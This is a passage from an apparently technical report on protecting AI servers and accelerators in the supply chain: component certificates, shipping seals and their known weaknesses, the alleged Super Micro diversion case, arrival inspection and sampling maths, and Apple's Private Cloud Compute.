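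Each method gives someone the power to make a swapped part look legitimate. The Trusted Computing Group lets any entity issue a platform certificate and leaves the verifier to decide which issuers to trust. If a buyer accepts deltas from every reseller, a dishonest employee at one of them can replace a card and sign a delta for the new one. Dell's method keeps this power with the manufacturer, but a large data centre might struggle to involve Dell's technicians in every repair. A reasonable compromise is to accept deltas only from companies named in the contract and match each delta to a repair or assembly order.

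### What NIST's demonstration tested

SP 1800-34 is the most detailed public trial of these records. NIST first worked with laptops from Dell, HP Inc. and Lenovo. It then added a Dell PowerEdge R650 server, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) ProLiant DL360 server, a machine built on an Intel server board, and three Seagate hard drives in a separate enclosure. The NSA contributed software for checking certificates, and the security company Eclypsium provided a firmware scanner.

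For acceptance tests, an administrator started most of the machines from NIST's own network instead of from their disks. The manufacturer's tool or the NSA's software then checked the certificate and compared the parts against it, while Eclypsium's scanner looked for unexpected or outdated firmware. Machines that passed went into an inventory that listed their components.

The Seagate drives went through a stronger test. Each drive used its private key to sign a fresh challenge and also provided a signed report of its firmware's hashes. The project team received the expected hashes privately and built them into the tool. Ideally, the verifier would have used values that Seagate had published.

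NIST also repeated some checks while machines were in use. The team tested Intel's tool with the component record of a different machine, then with the wrong platform certificate. Both checks failed, as they should. To test the NSA's software, they changed a virtual machine's hardware settings to imitate a component swap, and the system detected the change. These component checks covered laptops and the virtual machine. For servers in use, the project monitored firmware but did not report repeating the full parts comparison.

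These results show that the tools detect mismatches between a record and an honest inventory, but not how they would perform against an attacker. Diamond and colleagues state that the evaluation was not a red-team exercise (a simulated attack), and nobody on the project tried to build a part that would deceive the tools. They also excluded changes to the operating system and any protection that the customer could not verify electronically, such as a seal on a box. They left for future work both signed manifests of firmware reference values and a standard way to communicate securely with individual components.

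The guide describes the system as a prototype, and the NSA did not intend its software for production use.

### How far certificates cover GPU servers

NIST did not test any GPU servers, but manufacturers have started to offer certificates for them. Dell's *PowerEdge XE series*, a specification sheet for its AI servers, advertises the same certificate system, Secured Component Verification. The range includes the eight-accelerator XE9680.

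The certificate may not list the accelerators. A 2023 Dell manual lists baseboards, processors, memory, power supplies, drives, network cards, the BMC, the TPM and add-on cards, but has no separate entry for GPUs. A GPU on a plug-in card might count as an add-on card, but the XE9680's accelerators are modules on a separate board. Dell may have extended the list since. Before ordering, a buyer should ask for a sample certificate and check that it includes the serial number of every accelerator.

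A complete rack needs more certificates than a single machine. The 2020 specification lets an entry for a component point to that component's own certificate, so a rack's certificate could link to one for each tray, and each tray's certificate could link to one for each board. NVIDIA's GB200 rack would need 35 certificates for its trays and power shelves alone. This approach would work only if every supplier in the chain issued its certificates.

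### Microsoft's ledger of device identities

A platform certificate mainly helps the buyer after delivery. Microsoft wants to find problems earlier, so its Project Odyssey keeps a central database of the root-of-trust chips in its cloud servers, including TPMs and the Microsoft-designed Cerberus chip.

Each chip's identity is recorded during silicon manufacturing, and suppliers upload signed lists of these identities to the database. A ledger protects the database by accepting new entries but not letting anyone change old ones unnoticed. According to Microsoft, this reduces the risk of tampering, even by its own highly privileged operators.

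Suppliers can then check the identities as they assemble chips into components, components into blades (thin server modules), and blades into racks. Microsoft checks them again when a rack reaches the data centre, before each server joins the production network, and periodically after that. Lenovo, one of the suppliers, says it uses the process in its component and system factories and adds its own data to the record. If a board fails a check, someone probably swapped it after the last successful check. With a certificate that only the buyer checks, the buyer can't tell where on the route the swap happened.

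The database covers only devices with a root of trust, so it can reveal a swapped motherboard but not a swapped memory module or cable. The ledger also cannot correct a false entry, so if a supplier registers a malicious device, that device will pass every later check. Microsoft's account does not include figures for how many servers the system covers or how many swaps it has detected. Few other buyers are large enough to make their suppliers take part.

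### A worked comparison

Suppose a server arrives with a platform certificate and one delta certificate, but someone replaced a network card and soldered an interposer to the board in transit. An interposer sits between two components to read or alter the signals that pass between them. The table shows four entries from this example.

| Part | As built | As received | Record of a change | Result |
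|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 3 | Serial G-1003 | Serial G-1003 | None needed | Match |
| Memory module 7 | Serial M-2207 | Serial M-8815, same model | Delta certificate from the server builder | Match with the updated record |
| Network card 2 | Serial N-0412 | Serial N-9038, same model | None | Mismatch |
| Interposer between the BMC and its memory chip | Absent | Present but reports nothing | None | No mismatch |

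The server builder replaced the memory module after it failed a test, and signed a record of the change, called a delta. The new module passes the buyer's check if the buyer accepts the builder's deltas. Without the delta, the check would give the same result for the module as for the network card.

The comparison shows that the network card was swapped, but not why. A technician may have replaced a faulty card and forgotten the paperwork, or an attacker may have installed one with altered firmware. Staff should keep the server isolated until the supplier produces a repair record that staff can confirm independently. If the supplier cannot, staff should remove the card and keep it for examination. An HBOM would not have revealed the swap, because both cards are the same model.

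The interposer passes, and the buyer's tool would not produce a row for it. The table includes one only because the example assumes that we know the interposer is there.

### Silent parts and false serial numbers

Inventory software sends requests over a machine's electrical connections and lists only the components that respond. An interposer that only reads or changes passing signals does not need an address on those connections, and its designer has good reason not to give it one, so it can be missing from the list. A more detailed factory record would not help, because the interposer would still be missing from the inventory of the delivered machine. To find it, someone has to examine the circuit board itself, for instance by comparing it with a photograph or X-ray of a known-good one.

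The parts that do respond may give false information. A memory module stores its serial number in a small rewritable chip, so a counterfeiter can copy the number from a genuine module. Other details come from tables that the BIOS prepares for the operating system, and an altered BIOS could fill them with the factory's original values regardless of what is installed. Some manufacturers store the certificate on the machine, so an attacker may not have to guess these values. Starting the server from the buyer's own network, as NIST did, avoids malicious software on the disk but still relies on the BIOS.

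A part with its own private key is much harder to imitate, because someone who copied a Seagate drive's serial number still couldn't sign the challenge. But most parts in the lists above have no such key, so a matching serial number proves only that something reported the expected number. Buyers should therefore verify the BIOS and BMC firmware before they rely on an inventory that passes through it.

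## Shipping the equipment: seals, tracking and handover records

The buyer cannot check a server's platform certificate until someone unpacks the server and switches it on. Before then, the server may spend weeks in trucks, aircraft and warehouses. NSA staff have opened and altered equipment in transit. A custody procedure should give an attacker little time alone with the crate and leave evidence if someone opens it.

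The Transported Asset Protection Association, an industry group, publishes security requirements for warehouses and trucks, mainly to prevent theft. US customs runs a voluntary programme for importers, called CTPAT, aimed mainly at terrorism and smuggling. An AI buyer can start from these standards but has to add to them, because someone who installs an implant, unlike a thief, wants the load to arrive on time and look normal.

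### From factory dock to data-centre dock

The procedure begins with a representative of the buyer watching factory staff check the server against its platform certificate and pack it. The representative records which serial number went into which crate. Without an observer, an intact seal shows at most that the crate has stayed closed since factory staff shut it, and they could have packed the wrong machine.

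The observer then seals every opening with seals from the buyer's own stock, because a factory or carrier that supplied the seals could keep duplicates. Unused seals belong in a locked cabinet with a log.

Next, the observer photographs each seal in place and sends the photographs and seal numbers directly to the receiving team, through a system that the carrier cannot edit. The observer should sign the files digitally. A packing list taped to the crate is not enough, because anyone who replaces a seal can replace the list too. CTPAT also recommends sending photographs to the destination electronically.

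The buyer also needs to know which company's driver will collect the equipment. Freight brokers often pass loads to subcontractors, and thieves have collected cargo by posing as subcontractors. The contract should therefore ban subcontracting without permission, and dock staff should check the driver's identity and number plate against details received beforehand. Vetting a carrier means checking who owns it, how it screens drivers, and who can enter its warehouses.

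Every stop gives someone a chance to tamper with the crate. A direct flight avoids a transfer warehouse, and two drivers taking turns can avoid parking overnight. Shipping only when the data centre is ready keeps crates from waiting in storage for a power connection. Nevo's proposal to map shipping routes would help, because a map shows where crates sit unattended for longest. These measures make freight more expensive, but an eight-GPU server can cost several hundred thousand dollars, so the extra is probably a small part of the total cost.

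At each handover, both people check the seals, record the time, place and condition, and sign. The person taking the crate has a good reason to report damage, because otherwise the blame will fall on them. A record for one invented crate might look like this, with times in UTC:

| Time and place | Handover | Seal | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:10, factory dock | Observer to driver | 40718 | Intact, photographs sent |
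| Monday 17:35, departure airport | Driver to freight forwarder | 40718 | Intact |
| Wednesday 09:20, arrival airport | Forwarder to customs and back | 40718 removed, 88213 fitted | Officer had the crate open for 25 minutes while the forwarder's agent watched |
| Wednesday 13:00, arrival airport | Forwarder to second driver | 88213 | Intact |
| Wednesday 16:40, data-centre dock | Driver to receiving staff | 88213 | Intact |

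The seal on arrival differs from the one the observer fitted, but the record accounts for the change, just as a delta certificate documents a new memory module. Receiving staff should still confirm with the forwarder that customs opened the crate, using contact details they already had. The record also shows that the forwarder held the crate for nearly 40 hours from Monday to Wednesday, and nobody from another company checked it during that time. This is the part of the route most worth improving.

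### How seals work

A seal leaves evidence of entry but, unlike a lock, does not delay it. Johnston (2006), in *Research on Improving Cargo Security*, defines defeating a seal as opening it and resealing it, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. Tearing a seal off does not count, because the next inspector will see that it is missing.

Adhesive labels are the cheapest type of seal and suit cardboard boxes and the seams of a server's case. They are made to tear or reveal a hidden pattern when someone peels them. The inspector looks for damage, lifted edges and a wrong number.

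Bolt and cable seals go on the doors of trucks and shipping containers. A metal pin or cable locks permanently into a housing and normally has to be cut to open the door. The international standard for these seals, ISO 17712, calls the strongest grade "high security". Johnston objects to the name because the force needed to break a seal is a poor measure of how well it reveals tampering. According to NAVFAC, the US Navy's engineering command, the US defence department requires certain strap, cable or bolt seals for shipments of weapons or classified material and prohibits crimped lead seals altogether.

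A seal on a container's door protects only the door. Johnston warns that intruders can get in through the container's walls and make surprisingly good repairs. Each crate inside therefore needs its own seals, and the observer should photograph every side of each crate.

An electronic seal monitors an electrical cable or optical fibre and registers a break. Some models also log the time of the break, so the buyer can look up who had the crate then. The buyer has to trust the seal's electronics and clock, and someone has to read the log.

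Other seals use random patterns. A counterfeiter can print any serial number, but would struggle to reproduce the positions of hundreds of glitter flakes in a drop of clear resin. The observer photographs the pattern at the factory, and receiving staff photograph it again and compare the two images. Nuclear inspectors have long used a version made from a bundle of optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shining through the bundle makes a pattern unique to that seal. The method depends on protecting the first photograph from replacement and comparing the images carefully.

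### What the Los Alamos and Argonne teams found

Most of the public evidence on seals comes from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Vulnerability Assessment Team (VAT)*, the team worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, until it moved to Argonne, near Chicago, in October 2007.

Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 kinds of seal, including 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables, ten bolts and three electronic seals. They defeated all of them, using tools that anyone could buy and one person could carry. The 132 attacks they demonstrated took between three seconds and about two hours, with an average of 4.3 minutes. An attack cost $56 on average and never more than $750.

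The team kept adding to the sample. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covered 198 additional seals. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reported detailed results for 244 seals, about 19% of which had a role in nuclear safeguards. The table gives figures for the fastest attack on each seal.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
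| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The earlier figure averages every attack, while the later one averages only the fastest attack on each seal, so the lower average time does not mean that seals got worse after 1996.

The price of a seal had almost no effect on how long it took to defeat. Prices varied by a factor of 10,000, yet each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds. A buyer who replaces a cheap label with an expensive electronic seal may therefore gain very little.

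These times assume a well-practised person working alone, and Johnston notes that becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. The evidence that inspectors would have been fooled is uneven. For 14% of the 393 attacks, the seal's actual users or inspectors examined attacked seals and missed the tampering, half the time under blind or double-blind conditions. For another 52%, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. The team relied on its own judgement for the remaining 34%. Products have also changed in the past 20 years. Even so, a buyer should assume that a prepared attacker can defeat an ordinary seal, especially a state that can afford to buy hundreds for practice.

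Johnston found simple, cheap countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, and feasible but harder ones for another 27%. Most of the simple ones change how people install and inspect the seal, rather than the seal itself. Johnston recommends teaching inspectors the weaknesses of the particular seal they use, showing them attacked samples, and letting them practise. *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) recommends choosing a seal to suit the particular goods, adversary and staff, since no single seal is best.

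The Los Alamos team also built more than 20 prototypes of what it calls anti-evidence seals. An ordinary seal must preserve evidence of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives the attacker a chance to hide or erase that evidence. An anti-evidence seal stores secret information and erases it when someone opens the container. The attacker then has no evidence to remove, and cannot restore the secret without knowing it. Johnston's articles report no independent attempts to defeat these prototypes, so the idea has much less evidence behind it than the team's criticism of existing seals.

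*The Argonne Vulnerability Assessment Team* (Argonne National Laboratory, 2012) reports that the team had assessed well over 1,000 security devices, systems and programmes by 2012. That total includes locks, voting machines and fingerprint readers, so the number of seals is lower.

### Checking a seal properly

In *Security Seals on Voting Machines*, a study of New Jersey's use of seals, Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel argues that a seal's effectiveness depends on the procedure for applying and inspecting it. Even an excellent seal offers little protection for shipped equipment if the dock worker only checks that a seal is there.

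CTPAT teaches a routine for checking bolt seals: look at the seal and the door's locking parts, compare the number with the documents, tug the seal, then twist it to see whether it comes apart. This takes under a minute and catches careless tampering. For a shipment of accelerators, the receiving team should also compare the seal with the observer's photographs, under good light and at the same angle, with an unused seal of the same type beside it.

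Some inspectors will sign the form without looking at the seal. One remedy is to withhold the expected seal number, so that inspectors have to type in the number they read and the software can compare it with the one the observer sent. The buyer can also occasionally include a few crates with deliberately altered seals and count how many the staff report. Without such tests, the buyer can't tell whether a year with no reports means that there was no tampering or that inspectors weren't checking the seals.

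### What to do when a seal is wrong

The buyer should write this rule before the first shipment, because once a crate arrives, someone will be waiting to install the server. A seal is wrong if it is missing or damaged, or if it does not match the recorded number or the photograph. An unexplained delay or a missing signature should trigger the same rule even if the seal looks perfect, because attackers can easily defeat seals.

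Staff photograph the crate before touching anything, write the problem on the delivery papers, move the crate to a locked area and keep the seal as evidence. A security officer, who should not be responsible for the installation schedule, then contacts everyone who held the crate after the last good check. If a documented event such as a customs inspection explains the problem, the server gets a closer inspection than usual. If nothing explains it, the buyer can return the server or have specialists examine it, but should not connect it to a network in the meantime.

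The rule is much harder to follow for thousands of crates than for one. Suppose a data centre receives 5,000 crates, and 1% of untouched crates fail the seal check because a label peeled in the cold or someone miscopied a number. At four hours per investigation, staff would spend about 200 hours on the roughly 50 failures and probably find no attacker.

Suppose that someone tampered with one crate, and that the check has an 80% chance of catching it. With 50 false alarms expected, the chance that any given alarm is genuine is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 50), or about 1 in 60. If a skilled attacker reduces the chance of detection to 10%, that chance falls to about 1 in 500. Staff who have investigated dozens of peeling labels learn to dismiss the next one, usually correctly.

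Reducing false alarms is the best remedy. Labels that suit the temperature and surface will peel less often, and scanning a seal's number avoids copying errors. If false alarms fall from 1% to 0.1%, the number of investigations falls from 50 to five, and staff can take each one seriously. Photographs at every handover make the remaining investigations quicker because they show when the damage appeared.

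Investigating every bad seal is safer than investigating only those accompanied by a second warning, such as an unplanned stop. Requiring both warnings reduces the workload but misses any attacker who triggers only one. Buyers can use the second warning to decide which crate to examine first.

### The Super Micro indictment

Seals and signatures work best when both the sender and the recipient want the equipment to reach the address on the shipping papers. US prosecutors allege that in one very large case, some senders or recipients wanted it to go elsewhere.

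The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an indictment that a New York court unsealed on 19 March 2026. The defendants were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of a US server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The announcement does not name the server maker, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says that all three were associated with the company and that Supermicro is not a defendant.

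According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the company. A logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China without the export licence US law requires. The indictment lists Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 among the restricted chips (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*).

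Prosecutors say the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Prosecutors also accuse the defendants and the company's executives of preparing false documents that named the company as the final user.

Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to confirm that the servers were still in Southeast Asia. The indictment alleges that, to deceive them, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas, or "dummy" servers, where the company claimed to store the real ones. Some were in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. The US Commerce Department later arranged its own inspection. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked them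 in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded their work.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Sun will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. It also reports that a board-led investigation at Super Micro found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, though the company published few details.

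On 8 December 2026 prosecutors announced a new version of the indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used several companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and for customers in China. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao and Chang are still at large. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao, which remain allegations.

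### Labels and cryptographic challenges

If the allegations are true, the diversion began after delivery, so better seals between the factory and the customer would not have prevented it. The customer would have signed for every crate. The audits were the main chance to detect the diversion, but someone could prepare for them by moving stickers.

An inspector could have chosen servers at random, switched them on and issued each one a cryptographic challenge, as Dell's tool does on delivery, to check whether the machine itself, and not just its label, matched the invoice. A non-working replica has no private key, so it cannot answer the challenge.

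Inspectors could test a random sample of the machines instead of every one. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are dummies, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves on the day of the inspection.

Inspectors also have to connect directly to the server and cut off its other network connections. Otherwise, a dummy with a small computer inside could forward the challenge to the real server in another country and return its answer. The inspectors should challenge the accelerators too, since a diverter might leave the motherboards behind and ship only the accelerators.

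### Trackers in shipments

A tracker calculates its position from satellite signals and reports it over a mobile network. Many models also contain sensors for shock, temperature or light, and a light sensor can trigger an alarm when someone opens the crate. The buyer compares the reports with the planned route and calls the carrier if a truck stops somewhere unexpected.

Trackers are good at revealing ordinary theft and delays, but a capable attacker can make them report a false position. Johnston notes that civilian GPS signals have no encryption or authentication, and his team showed that even unsophisticated attackers could feed a receiver false signals. Encrypting the tracker's reports does not help, because the position is already wrong when the tracker encrypts it. Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate their public signal, but this helps only if the tracker's receiver checks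 the authentication. Johnston suggests looking for implausible data, such as impossible accelerations or signals that are too strong. Comparing the tracker's position with the one from the truck's own location system also helps.

Some shippers also use RFID tags, which transmit a serial number to a nearby reader. Johnston considers them fine for inventory but poor for security, because people can easily remove, copy or jam them.

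The more basic problem is that a tracker reports its own location rather than the equipment's. If someone takes it out of the crate and leaves it in the warehouse, the map will show that the shipment has arrived safely. Hiding a second tracker makes this harder.

In August 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, reported that US officials had secretly placed trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to end up in China. One source said a 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. Others in the trade described resellers finding and removing trackers. Reuters did not establish how many shipments had trackers or how many diversions they revealed.

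Hidden trackers are a problem for honest buyers because receiving staff who find an undocumented device with a radio inside a server cannot tell by looking whether the police or a spy put it there. The manufacturer may not know either. Staff should treat the device as possible tampering. They should isolate the server, leave the device in place, and ask the manufacturer and the authorities about it through contacts they already have. A tracker in the packaging stops being useful once staff unpack the server, and locating a chip in use requires other methods.

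## Inspecting and admitting machines on arrival

A server can arrive with its seal intact and still contain an implant, so receiving staff should treat every server as suspect and connect it to the production network only after it passes inspection.

### The order of acceptance work

Some checks destroy the evidence for others. Opening the crate breaks the seals, and supplying power starts the firmware, which an attacker may have written to erase its own traces. Staff should therefore finish the physical checks before they plug the server in. A sensible order is:

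1. Put the crate in quarantine, meaning a locked room with cameras and no connection to the production or management networks.
2. Check the seals and packaging against the observer's photographs.
3. Weigh the unpacked server and compare the result with the factory's figure.
4. Open the case and look for extra parts, loose cables, fresh solder and labels that do not match.
5. Photograph the circuit boards and compare them with images of a known-good board.
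6. X-ray a sample of the boards and test them electrically.
7. Connect the server to an isolated test network, compare its parts with its platform certificate and check its firmware.
8. Test the security features on a sample of accelerators.
9. Admit the server to the production network.

A server's BMC usually starts when the server is plugged in, even if nobody presses the power button, so staff should first make sure that the BMC's network port leads only to the test network. Two people should work together throughout, since anyone left alone with an open server could alter it. If the server fails a check, it stays in quarantine and the security officer takes over, as with a bad seal.

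Steps 4 to 6 are much harder when machines arrive as complete racks. NVIDIA's GB200 rack has 27 compute and switch trays, and to photograph the boards inside a tray, staff have to pull it out and often disconnect its coolant hoses. The contract should specify whether this affects the warranty. A buyer can instead inspect the trays at the integrator's factory before workers assemble the rack, but then depends on seals for the rest of the journey.

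### What each test can see on a server board

Weighing a machine takes a minute and can expose an empty case or a missing accelerator. It cannot detect small implants, because a server with eight GPUs can weigh more than 100 kilograms and a chip the size of a grain of rice weighs a small fraction of a gram.

Photographs are better at finding small parts. Software can align a picture of the delivered board with a picture of a good one and mark every part that was added, removed or moved. The result depends heavily on the reference. If the factory put an implant in every board and the buyer uses the first delivery as the reference, every board will pass. A safer reference is a board that the buyer obtained through another distributor and had specialists examine in detail. For tampering in transit, the best reference is a photograph of the same board, taken at the factory by the buyer's observer.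 It also avoids false alarms from legitimate differences between boards, such as a capacitor from the manufacturer's second supplier.

*PDNPulse* (2022), a paper on detecting altered circuit boards, notes that images of a board's surface cannot reveal sophisticated counterfeits. These images also don't show anything underneath a chip or between the board's layers.

X-rays can show hidden wires and buried parts. They also show the size of the silicon die inside a chip's package and the position of the wires attached to it, but little about its transistors, according to *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023). An X-ray might therefore expose a counterfeit with the wrong die, but detecting altered logic requires other methods. *PDNPulse* reports that capturing a board's full internal structure with X-rays is expensive and requires desoldering components. Few buyers will desolder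 a working accelerator board, so most will have to accept images taken with the parts in place, where dense metal hides some areas.

An electrical test sends a small signal into the board at many frequencies and measures the impedance, or how strongly the circuit opposes the signal, at each one. An extra chip can change the impedance. Some methods measure a single wire or group of wires, so they detect only devices attached there. *PDNPulse* instead measures the network that distributes power, because that network reaches every part of the board. With a standard laboratory instrument, it detected both tampering and counterfeits on a wide range of boards.

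The frequency at which an impedance difference appears gives a clue to its location. *ChipletQuake* (2025) explains that voltage regulators and other parts on the board dominate the impedance at low frequencies, while the chip and its package dominate at very high frequencies. Electrical tests can also compare a chip's leakage current and timing with those of genuine chips. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes such tests as faster than detailed imaging and potentially harmless to the part, so they are attractive for screening.

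Impedance also varies slightly between good boards, and a small implant may change it by less than this normal variation. Before relying on the method, a buyer should solder a harmless chip to a spare board of the same model and see whether the test finds it.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and packaging | Careless opening in transit | Skilled resealing, changes made before packing |
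| Weight | Dummy servers, missing accelerators | Small implants, swapped parts of equal weight |
| Visual check | Added boards or cables, fresh solder, wrong labels | Parts under heat sinks, good counterfeits |
| Comparison of photographs | Added, missing or moved parts on the surface | Hidden layers, different silicon in an identical package |
| X-ray | Buried parts and wires, wrong die size | Altered logic, areas behind dense metal |
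| Electrical test | Added parts, some counterfeits | Changes smaller than normal variation |
| Comparison with the platform certificate | Parts with the wrong serial number | Silent parts, copied serial numbers |

The physical tests also miss altered firmware, since a memory chip looks the same whatever code it contains, so a server that passes all of them still needs its firmware verified.

Thiergart and colleagues require physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. They suggest X-rays, electrical tests and material analysis. Material analysis can help expose an old chip that has been given a new surface. The NIST text they build on lists reasons for an extra inspection, including new packaging, a different factory and a different seller. A buyer could use this list to decide which shipments need a larger sample.

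### Testing the accelerator's security features

A genuine, unaltered accelerator may still lack a protection that the contract requires, or have it switched off. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to test a sample of accelerators for this before accepting them. They name three things to verify but leave the test methods to the buyer.

The first is that memory isolation blocks the host, the server that the accelerator is plugged into. A tester could load a recognisable pattern into the accelerator's protected memory, then take full administrator rights on the host and try to read the pattern back. The tester should try using the normal driver, direct access to the accelerator's memory addresses, and transfers by another device in the server. Each attempt should return an error or unreadable data. Because Blackwell's isolation relies on the CPU, the test needs the same CPU model, firmware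 and settings as the production servers.

To test attestation, the tester sends the accelerator a fresh random number and asks for a signed report that includes it. The signature should trace back to the manufacturer's root certificate, and the measurements should match the reference values. The tester should also send the verifier an old report and one with a changed measurement, both of which it should reject. If it accepts either, the fault may lie in the buyer's own software, and it is useful to learn this before thousands of machines depend on that software.

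The third test checks whether the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. The tester changes one byte in a copy of the official firmware, which invalidates the signature, and tries to install it. Some devices accept a file and reject it only at the next start, so the tester has to restart the accelerator and check which version is running. This test can leave a faulty accelerator unusable, so the contract should specify who pays if that happens.

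These tests are good at finding design faults and wrong settings. If every accelerator of a model lets the host read its memory, testing the first one will reveal the fault. The tests are much worse at detecting tampering with individual units. An attacker who adds a hidden way to read the memory would leave the normal protections working, so the unit would pass all three tests. The NIST control behind this requirement also covers modifications and updates, so the buyer should repeat the tests when new firmware arrives.

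### How many machines to inspect

Thiergart and colleagues do not give a sample size. The right size depends on how many altered machines the buyer expects and how often an inspection detects one.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 servers contain an implant, and the buyer inspects 100 chosen at random. Each altered server has a 99% chance of escaping inspection, so the chance that all ten escape is about 0.99^10, or 90%. The inspection therefore has only about a 10% chance of finding at least one altered server, even if inspectors never miss an implant in a server they check.

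In general, if a buyer inspects *n* of *N* machines, *K* machines are altered, and an inspection recognises an alteration with probability *p*, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

1 − (1 − *pn*/*N*)^*K*

The buyer has to inspect about 2,600 of the 10,000 servers to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one, assuming inspectors recognise every alteration they examine. If they recognise only half, the buyer has to inspect about 5,200.

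| Servers inspected out of 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one of 10, perfect inspection | Same, if inspection recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 500 | 40% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 40% |
| 2,600 | 95% | 75% |
| 5,200 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.9% |

The last column assumes that inspectors have an independent 50% chance of noticing each implant, which may be far too optimistic. An attacker would probably use the same implant in all ten servers, and if it sits where the buyer's X-ray machine cannot image it, X-raying all 10,000 servers would find none. Adding a different kind of test would then help much more than X-raying more servers.

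Finding one altered server is also much easier than finding all of them. A sample of 2,600 contains on average 2.6 of the ten altered ones, which leaves more than seven in the fleet. The buyer should therefore decide in advance that one confirmed implant will keep the whole delivery out of service and lead to a full inspection of every server that came from the same factory or travelled the same route, including those already in use.

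Sampling works better when the problem is widespread. If a batch of counterfeit parts affects 100 of the 10,000 servers, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If an attacker alters only one server, the sample must contain 9,500 servers to have the same chance of including it.

As in an audit for dummy servers, staff should wait until the servers arrive and then randomly choose which ones to inspect, so that an attacker cannot keep altered machines out of the sample.

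### When to check every machine

Every server should go through the quick checks, including those of its seals, its weight and its match with the platform certificate. Prowess' *What Is the Best Supply-Chain Solution to Verify Server Configurations?*, a comparison hosted on Dell's website, timed two manufacturers' tools on a server with a part that did not match its factory record. Dell's tool took 28 seconds and HPE's took 659 seconds, mostly for manual steps such as installing the tool and downloading certificates. At those speeds, checking 10,000 servers one after another would take about 78 hours with Dell's tool and 1,830 hours with HPE's. Even the longer time is manageable for a team that checks many servers at once.

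Most buyers will have to limit X-ray inspection to a sample of servers. If imaging one server's boards and examining the result took two hours, 2,600 servers would need 5,200 hours of work and all 10,000 would need 20,000 hours.

Some machines should get the full set of tests whether or not they are in the sample. A thief needs only one server with access to the complete weights, so a buyer who fears theft by a capable state should inspect every server that will hold them, or at least keep that group small. Other good candidates are the management network's switches, because there are few of them and each can reach many BMCs, and any server with an unexplained seal, delay or repair.

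### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute system, which runs AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, is the best-documented example of these steps for AI servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) says the system should protect users even from attackers who can physically tamper with servers in the supply chain.

At the factory, staff inventory each server's components and take high-resolution images of them. They then seal the server and activate a tamper switch, which registers when someone opens the case. After the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the work.

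A server that passes inspection receives a certificate for keys rooted in its Secure Enclave, the part of an Apple chip that protects secrets. Users' phones and laptops refuse to send data to any server without a valid certificate, so an uninspected server sneaked into a rack would receive none of their data.

Staff issue the certificates in a formal ceremony, which the accounting firm EY describes in its 2026 audit report. People from three separate Apple teams must take part. A single ceremony may cover thousands of servers, so a software toolkit automates most of the work. Staff first confirm that they are using an approved version of the toolkit. Each server must pass five checks. The toolkit also compares the server's measurements with approved values in a public log. The devices that sign the certificates stay offline, and the toolkit checks that they have not issued certificates outside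 a ceremony.

The toolkit can also run a single check on one server and show which data sources it queried, so that a person can repeat the check by hand. This guards against an attacker who alters the toolkit to make every server pass.

Apple also plans for inspections that miss something. Each request is encrypted for only a small group of servers, and the system that selects the group cannot identify the user. An attacker who controls one server can read a small share of requests but cannot easily direct a particular person's requests to that server. This approach suits a service with millions of separate requests, but it would not protect model weights, since every server that runs a model needs them.

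### What the auditor tested

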